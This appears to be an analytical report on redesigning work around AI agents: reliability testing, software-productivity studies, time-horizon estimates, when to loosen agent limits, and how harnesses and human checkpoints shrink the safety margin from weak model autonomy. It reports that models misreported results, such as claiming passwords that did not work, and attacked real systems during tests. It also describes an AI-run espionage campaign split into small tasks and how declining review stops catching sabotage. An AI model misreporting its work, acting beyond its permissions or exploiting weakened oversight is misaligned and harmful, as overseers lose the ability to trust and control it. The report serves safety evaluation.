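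Targeted tests need fewer runs. If a risky kind of request makes up 1% of the total, 3,000 clean runs on that kind alone show that the agent fails on it less than once in 1,000 times, which adds less than one failure per 100,000 requests overall. This works only for risks somebody has identified. Where a program can enforce a limit, such as a maximum refund, checking that the limit holds on every route is usually easier than collecting hundreds of thousands of clean runs.

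### Evidence from programming

Programming has the best data for these tests, because software teams record nearly every change they make. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging adds it to the product.

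| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer doubled, though He and colleagues can confidently attribute only part of the increase to AI. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

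It is much weaker evidence that the company removed failures. The researchers estimate that with AI use, pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, reversals by 1.4 and bug fixes by 2.6. Reversals therefore fell as a share of pull requests, even though their number grew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. Developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault, and people were now reading less of the code. Two weeks is also too short to catch slow problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

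The evidence that checking moved is much stronger. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and automated tools took over much of the reading. The study did not measure how many defects those tools miss, so some failures may now be hidden.

Other projects show a similar but less certain pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

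Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work further, to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple after adopting all three |
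|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks in reviewing, combining and releasing code. If they are right, AI has moved the constraint from writing code to these later stages.

It's also possible that some of the extra code is padding or has little value, or that each release contains more than it used to. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not. The apps may be worse, or users may not have found them yet. The study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so it can't show whether failures per release rose or fell.

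A software company could settle much of this with its own experiment. It could give every pull request an automated review, add a human review for a random half, and track defects in both halves for several months. It would need about 3,800 pull requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between defect rates of 2% and 3%. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have collected enough in just over a month.

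## When to loosen the constraints as models improve

A redesign that passes these tests may not stay useful for long, because the firm built it around one model and a better one will probably arrive within months. The firm can build now and risk soon having to remove what it built, or avoid the engineering work by waiting for the better model, in which case it must accept the current failures or leave the cases to staff.

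### The case for waiting

The best-known argument for waiting, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), predates today's agents. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit more computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. He accepts that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but argues that it later holds progress back, partly because it takes time away from work on the general method.

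Sutton was writing about research, but some developers apply his argument to harnesses. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that almost all harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models", and that teams that treat their harness as permanent will spend a year removing it. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, argues that a harness that restricts a stronger model wastes some of the model's ability.

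Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a small example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so engineers made the harness reset its context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, so the resets were no longer needed. SWE-agent's developers dropped most of their special interface for a similar reason.

Models are also improving quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. At that pace, the best models' horizons would roughly triple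 during a six-month redesign.

### Replies to the bitter lesson

Sutton's examples concern knowledge built into the program, such as an expert's idea of a good chess position. A limit on permissions doesn't tell an agent how to do the task, so the bitter lesson does not obviously apply to it. Some harnesses also use extra computation much as Sutton recommends. *Meta-Harness* describes a system in which a coding agent reads the records of earlier runs, works out where they failed, and proposes a better harness. The resulting harnesses beat the strongest hand-made ones on benchmarks in text classification, mathematics and coding. If this also works on business tasks, the bitter lesson is a reason to automate the design of harnesses rather than remove them.

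Better models may also make new kinds of harness useful. *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (Bob, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the range of interesting harnesses "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves." A Berkeley paper described in TechTalks' *Why the future of agentic AI is all about the harness* (2026) calls the story of progress through bigger models "incomplete" for agents, because their tools, memory and outside services also determine how they behave.

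*Agent Harness Engineering* goes further and says the harness causes most of the gap between what models can do and what users see them do. Vats and Golev provide some evidence against that in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 coding tasks. The choice of harness changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed the success rate by no more than eight percentage points, or four tasks. All three were general-purpose harnesses, so one built for a particular firm's work might make more difference.

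*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) gives a different reason to start early. It argues that a technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change, however fast inventors improve it. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rearranged the whole floor to suit it. If AI is similar, a firm that waits for a better model will still have most of the reorganising to do when the model arrives.

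METR's November tests included work that requires judgment, such as designing evaluations, and its staff found none of the models' evaluations useful. In more recent comments reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and wanted much more work on measuring how well they do such tasks.

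Some checkpoints also exist because someone has to be accountable for the decision, as at the Danish agency. A firm should drop such a checkpoint only when the law or contract behind it allows.

### What a 27-hour horizon means at 99%

A 27-hour horizon may seem to make short, supervised runs unnecessary. But it describes tasks on which the model fails half the time. If the failure rate is constant over the length of a task, as in Ord's half-life model, the horizon at a success rate q is

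horizon = 27 hours × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

At 99%, that is about 23 minutes.

Even this may be too generous. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. METR takes both figures from a fitted logistic curve, so the table also shows what a curve of the same shape would imply for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

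| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |

The rows above 80% are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, because those two trends are very similar. The 99% horizon would then also double every few months but remain a small fraction of the 50% horizon.

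The 50% figures are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon could be anywhere from five minutes to about an hour. METR has since added longer tasks, which should reduce this uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

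Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks lasting 30 minutes. Both of the table's estimates of the 99% horizon fall in that range. If success rates barely change across it, small errors in measuring them could put the 99% horizon almost anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes.

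Success rates on real work are lower than these horizons might suggest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, unaided success on research tasks at OpenAI rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If agents are equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, both increases imply that the hourly failure rate halved about every seven and a half months, roughly half as fast as METR's trend suggests. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

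Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply, and 41 times as long as Google's imply. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, because Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of model ability instead of METR's measurements. Researchers may also delegate some impossible tasks, and if more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon. But the gap is large enough that a firm should not base its limits on a benchmark.

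### A break-even calculation

A firm can estimate whether a redesign will pay for itself before a better model makes it unnecessary. Suppose a redesign costs $60,000 to build, prevents $12,000 of losses a month, and needs $2,000 a month in upkeep (the figures are invented). The firm changes its model every three months, and each change has a 25% chance of breaking the redesign, at a cost of $12,000. That adds an average of $1,000 a month. Removing the redesign at the end costs $3,000. If newer models did no better on these cases, the redesign would break even after

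$63,000 / ($12,000 − $2,000 − $1,000) = 7 months

But if newer models make fewer of these mistakes, the redesign saves less each month. When errors are rare and the failure rate is constant over a task, the error rate on a given task halves each time the horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every H months, the monthly saving falls from $12,000 to $6,000 after H months and to $3,000 after 2H. At that point the saving only covers the running costs, so the firm should remove the redesign. The total gain by then, after all costs, is about $6,984 × H − $63,000.

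| Losses halve every | Firm removes the redesign after | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months | −$38,000 |
| 7.5 months | 15 months | −$11,000 |
| 9 months | 18 months | About zero |
| 12 months | 24 months | +$21,000 |
| 24 months | 48 months | +$105,000 |

This firm should wait, whether models improve at METR's pace or at the slower pace in OpenAI's internal data. But both rates come from tasks that models often fail, and the rare failures left in a mature system may disappear more slowly. Some won't disappear at all, such as those caused by a program that never reports its errors. A firm can estimate H for its own work by running the last two or three models on the same saved cases.

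Forecasting the pace is hard even for specialists. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours, which is quite close to the January forecast, although METR had changed its tasks.

Small redesigns do best in this calculation. A file of written guidance that costs $2,000 and prevents $2,000 of losses a month pays for itself in just over a month, even at METR's pace. Redesigns that are quick to build also do better, because the savings shrink while the engineers are still working. Limits on permissions are often cheap, and they guard against large, rare losses that an average would understate. Saved test cases and error logs are worth collecting even if the firm decides to wait, because they remain useful whichever model it adopts next.

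### Widening the limits in stages

A firm that wants to loosen an agent's limits can first run it in parallel with people, so that both handle the same cases but only the people's answers take effect. This shows how the agent performs beyond its current limits without letting it do any damage. When the two disagree, somebody has to work out who was right, since staff make mistakes too. The method works less well for conversations, because the customer never sees the agent's questions and so can't answer them.

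The agent can then start to act on one type of case. An average success rate is a poor guide to which type to choose. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that can recognise the tasks its agent reliably completes may be able to give it some that are far longer than the 99% horizon suggests.

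It is better to change one limit at a time. If a shop raises its refund ceiling from $500 to $1,000 and stops reviewing refunds in the same week, it may not notice a rise in errors, and won't know which change caused the rise. The shop could raise the ceiling first, while a manager still approves every refund above $500. If the manager finds few mistakes, the shop could review only a random sample. It should leave the two-day hold on payments until last, because the hold limits the damage from mistakes the manager misses.

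The firm should also decide in advance what would make it restore the old limit. Suppose it accepts a 1% error rate on a new type of refund, audits 100 of these refunds at random each week, and restores the old limit if it finds four or more errors. If the true rate stays at 1%, the firm will restore the limit needlessly about once a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the firm will detect the change within one week 74% of the time and within two weeks 93% of the time. A single very costly mistake should also be enough reason to restore the limit.

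Tightening the constraints again also requires people who can take the cases back. Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they don't practice, and a firm that has moved its experienced staff to other work may be unable to restore the old arrangement.

After each model change, the firm needs to test again, because a model that is better on average can be worse on one type of case. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. A firm with fewer types of task may need less time, but testing is still a regular expense if it changes models every quarter.

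A model change is also a good time to remove constraints. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes deciding what to remove as part of designing a harness. *Agent Harness Engineering* recommends adding a constraint only after a real failure, and removing it only when a capable model has made it redundant. A firm can test for redundancy by switching off one constraint at a time and rerunning its saved cases. This works for common failures, but a few hundred saved cases probably won't reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases. A constraint that guards against such a rare failure is therefore worth keeping if it adds little overhead.

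### How much autonomy users grant

Few users widen limits so methodically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

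Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent but supervise it differently. That is plausible, but a user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt it. The higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch as many mistakes as they did before. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. In a later Anthropic experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that some of the added autonomy comes from habit.

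The longest one in a thousand turns also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

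Anthropic contrasts the turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. Turn length measures how long the agent runs, while the horizon measures how long a person would need to do the task. A five-hour horizon at 50% success implies only about four minutes at 99% if the failure rate is constant, so users who need reliable results may have good reason to keep the agent on short tasks.

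Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could see only single actions that customers' agents took through its API. It estimates that 80% of these actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had some human involvement, and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and the data cover only Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as tasks grow longer, so the tasks that most need supervision may get the least.

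Agents also limit themselves by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This safeguard is useful, but it works only when the model detects its own uncertainty. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that agents still need help with long tasks. Over six months at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

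### Whether a clean record justifies looser limits

A year without harm depends on both the agent and the limits placed on it, so it doesn't by itself show that the limits are too tight. Suppose a manager who catches 80% of wrong refunds reviews 1,000 of an agent's large refunds, and no wrong refund gets through. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of refunds are errors that get past the manager. Since only a fifth of errors get past, the agent's own error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Without the manager, 15 of the next 1,000 refunds could be wrong.

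The manager's log is much more informative. If it shows that the manager stopped eight wrong refunds, removing the review would let through about eight more per thousand. If the manager stopped none, the firm should plant some wrong refunds to check that the manager is reading them. The empty log is good evidence that the agent rarely errs only if the manager catches the planted refunds.

A clean record is even weaker evidence about work the agent has not done. Three thousand flawless runs of ten steps put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 per step. If that rate stayed the same, a run of 100 steps would have less than a 1% chance of failure, but Zhao's experiments showed that the rate per step can rise when the task gets longer. Refunds under $500 may also involve different products, customers and kinds of fraud from larger ones. A clean record on small refunds is a good reason to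 start a parallel run on larger ones, but the firm should wait for the results before letting the agent pay them.

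## What redesign means for weak autonomy as a safety margin

A firm can use a model to complete long jobs that the model could not finish alone by narrowing tasks, building better tools and placing people at a few checkpoints. People who want to cause harm can do the same with the same model. This is a problem for AI developers and their outside reviewers because their case that current models are safe rests partly on what those models cannot do alone.

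### The argument from inability

The safety margin is the protection that comes from a model being unable to carry out long harmful projects by itself. A model may know a great deal about breaking into computers or about dangerous biology, but such a project also requires planning, completing many steps in order, noticing when one goes wrong, and recovering. If the model can't do this, a person has to, and few people have both the skill and the wish to do harm.

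Inability has advantages over other protections. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still comply if the user disguises them, and nobody yet knows how to verify that a model has good aims. A model that can't finish a harmful project is safe in that respect, whatever its aims or its user's requests. Inability can also provide a warning, because a model that attempts too much leaves failed attempts that people can find.

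Weak autonomy looks like a wide safety margin because errors compound. If a harmful project has 20 stages, a model that gets each stage right 80% of the time will complete the whole project about once in 87 attempts.

### Who relies on it

Anthropic's risk reports show how the argument is used. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by taking misaligned actions, which are actions that go against their developer's intentions. It rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because of Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities.

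In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. This part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly that they could not do much harm unnoticed. Later claims concern the models' alignment and the company's monitoring. Anthropic lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

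METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that the risk was probably low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If they are right, much of the protection will disappear as the models improve, unless other safeguards improve too.

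OpenAI's safety framework also refers to autonomy in defining its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. A model that needed a person's decision at four points in every attack might meet neither test, even if it did nearly all the work. The lower "High" level, which also requires safeguards, covers part of this gap.

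### What redesign can add

The objection to relying on weak autonomy for safety is that the length of project an agent can complete depends not just on its model but also on its harness, its environment and the people who help it. MAKER, for example, made over a million correct moves by assigning a small model one move at a time.

The 20-stage project shows how much difference this can make. In the table below, the model has an 80% chance of getting a stage right on every attempt. Where it can retry, somebody recognises every failure, and the model gets up to three attempts per stage.

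| Conditions | Chance of completing all 20 stages | Chance of at least one success in 30 such projects |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per stage | 1% | 29% |
| Three attempts, and failures do no harm | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| Three attempts, and each failure has a 20% chance of ending the project | 35% | Nearly 100% |
| Three attempts, and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the project | 9% | 95% |

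If failures are harmless, the project needs only about 25 attempts and 25 checks. This calculation assumes that failures are independent. It would be far too optimistic if the model always got one stage wrong, and somebody else would then have to do that stage.

How far redesign helps with harmful work therefore depends on whether the people running the agent control its environment, can easily retry, can easily check the results, and have skilled people at the checkpoints, and on whether one success is enough. The last condition often favours an attacker. A shop needs nearly all its refunds to be right, but an intruder may be satisfied with getting into one company out of thirty.

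| Condition | AI research inside a developer | Cyberattacks | Physical or biological work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the environment | Almost complete | Over the attacker's own tools, but not the victim's systems | Little outside a professional laboratory |
| Cheap retries | Usually, except for large training runs | Until a failure alerts the victim | Seldom |
| Checkable results | For code and speed, less so for research judgment | Often | Often slow and difficult |
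| Skilled people at checkpoints | Many | In well-funded groups | Few |
| One success is enough | Often, for a discovery | Often | Sometimes, and the harm could be extreme |

### AI research inside laboratories

AI developers meet these conditions best. The danger is that AI will speed up AI research so much that developers build powerful models faster than they can make them safe. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

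OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company now had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Other firms have similarly redesigned work so that agents do bounded tasks and people make the judgments at checkpoints.

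OpenAI's November figures show why success without help is a poor measure of what agents can do in work redesigned around them. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help, so the total was more than twice what they completed alone. OpenAI is also rich enough to afford retries. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day.

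Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misread detailed instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. But a supervising researcher could often correct a badly chosen measure in a few minutes, so this conclusion does not show how much faster a supervised team could work.

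METR had already made a similar point about Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had inferred a very low risk from its model's inability to replace entry-level researchers, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence showed that the model could not do the research.

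Anthropic has since changed its threshold to what SiliconANGLE describes as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began to speed it up. This is a better test because it measures the model, harness and staff together, but it is harder to apply. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before. This was partly because the company's best task-based tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

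In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

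Faster work on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same amount. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many other bottlenecks. The GitHub developers described earlier likewise wrote far more code after adopting AI tools, but their releases rose much less. Reliance on human judgment may slow AI research in the same way, but this limit may not be permanent, because AI developers have a strong commercial incentive to remove it.

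### Espionage with people at a few decisions

The best-known example outside the laboratory is a spying operation that Anthropic described in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it.

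The group had built a harness that divided the operation into small tasks, so it did not need a model that could run the whole campaign alone. An evaluator would probably have concluded that a model could not, because a leading model at the time, such as GPT-5, had a time horizon of only about two hours.

Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was less of an obstacle for a group with skilled people, who could check the claims.

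If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, and that share reflects their time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. This is a serious gain for a group that already has experts. The share is much weaker evidence that a beginner could run such a campaign, because the few decisions left to people may have required most of the skill.

Anthropic detected the operation and banned the accounts, so its monitoring provided some protection when the model's limitations no longer did. A developer cannot monitor an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download it and run it privately. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models up to early 2026 and found that open-weight models were closer to the leading ones in cyber capability than in 2025, when they lagged by six to ten months. It cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the larger jumps that the leading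 models made afterwards.

### The reply that real targets resist

A good reply to the objection is that most of the redesigns that make agents reliable depend on someone changing the environment where the agent works. An attacker can improve the agent's tools and practise elsewhere, but cannot give the victim's network clearer error messages or an undo button. The victim can also make the network harder for the agent by restricting permissions and setting alarms, so that a failed attempt can end the attack. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of doing so, the attack's success rate in the 20-stage example falls from 85% to 9%.

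Until recently, tests provided little evidence about attacks on well-protected targets. The AI Security Institute noted that its cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks, had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these ranges, a simulated 32-step attack, and did so in three of ten attempts (AI Security Institute).

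The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the range as a company network whose design had gone through a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute published the results in December, and Constantin reports them in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

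| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. A security team would also have had a median of 15 hours to notice the attack.

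But the test weakens the reply. Careful design alone did not stop the models, and they needed no human help. They also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. An agent that can do this supplies part of its own harness, so an attacker has less to redesign.

Tests on real products still show some resistance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

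A developer may struggle to keep this margin while selling more capable agents. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute says cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. The abilities that let an agent recover from a failed test in a customer's code also help it recover from a failed step in an attack.

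Firms may also make their own systems easier to attack when they prepare them for agents. Clear errors and complete, well-described commands can help an intruder's agent as much as the firm's own, leaving the attacker with less to redesign. Companies that build agent interfaces should therefore strengthen containment at the same time, through measures that help only the firm, such as narrow permissions, separate keys and independent backups.

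### Physical and biological work

The safety margin is probably widest when a project requires physical work. Each retry takes time, materials and equipment, and may attract attention. Results can be slow to appear and hard to interpret. Much of the skill comes from practice, and a beginner often cannot tell whether the instructions were wrong or the work was done badly, so another attempt may repeat the mistake.

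A professional laboratory meets more of the conditions because it has trained staff, reliable equipment and ways to check results. But the people best able to fill the gaps in a model's ability also need its help least, and colleagues, managers and safety rules make a laboratory harder to misuse.

This protection comes mainly from the difficulty of the work rather than the model's lack of autonomy, so it may last longer than the margin in cybersecurity. It could still shrink if laboratories automate more of their work and give agents access to equipment. Those laboratories would need to control who can use the equipment and for what. The possible harm is so great that even a small chance of success is a serious concern.

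Other safeguards can lapse without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a model that screens for dangerous use, and raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. During those months, the company relied more than it realised on the difficulty of the physical work for protection.

### How trust removes a second protection

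An agent's unreliability protects people in two ways. The agent may be unable to finish a harmful project, and firms keep human reviewers at checkpoints because they expect it to make mistakes. The reviewers mostly look for ordinary errors, but they may also notice sabotage or misuse. As the agent improves, both protections can weaken at once.

Suppose a software team's agent makes mistakes in 5% of its changes. A reviewer reads every change and catches 80% of the mistakes, so ten get through per 1,000 changes. A new model then cuts the error rate to 0.1%, and the team reviews only a random 5% of changes. About one mistake per 1,000 changes now gets through, a tenfold improvement. But if the reviewer would recognise a deliberately harmful change half the time, the chance of catching one has fallen from 50% to 2.5%.

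The team's decision is reasonable if it considers only ordinary errors, and its records will show that quality has improved. But the review also protected against sabotage, and the team can remove that protection without meaning to, because nobody introduced the review for that purpose. The loss will not show up in the error rate, since deliberate harm may be too rare to appear in the data.

There is some evidence of this pressure. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as output doubled. Claude Code users auto-approve more actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's Risk Report lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions by models used inside the company. If these reviews become less frequent or less careful as the models improve, a safety argument that counts inability and human review as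 independent protections will overstate how safe the company is.

Firms can avoid some of this by deciding separately which checkpoints guard against deliberate harm. A low error rate is a good reason to stop reading an agent's routine changes, but not to let it alter its own permissions or switch off its monitoring without approval. Containment also helps because it does not depend on the agent being incompetent. An agent without access to a company's backups cannot delete them, however capable it becomes.

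### What evaluators should test

To find out how much of the margin remains, evaluators should test a model both alone and with the best available harness and some human help. They currently have limited time for this. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its preliminary assessment. It ran a small number of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

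A fuller test would compare four arrangements on the same tasks: the model alone in a standard harness, the model in a harness built for that kind of work, the same harness with limited human help, and people working without the model. The last arrangement is essential because an expert who succeeds with the model might have succeeded without it. Evaluators should also vary the skill of the helpers, since the safety margin may hold against beginners but not against a well-funded group.

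When a model gets stuck, the evaluator should supply the missing step, record it and let the run continue. On the institute's 32-step range, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. That average is more informative than the three complete runs, but it does not show whether the other attempts would have needed one hint or ten to finish. If one hint would have been enough, the safety margin depended on how few people could give it.

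Results should therefore include the amount of human help per success. Suppose a model completes 5% of projects alone but 70% with three ten-minute interventions from an expert. The expert then spends about 43 minutes per success, compared with 40 hours to do the same project without the model. A threshold based on that figure would be harder to satisfy by accident than one based on whether the model can act "without human intervention".

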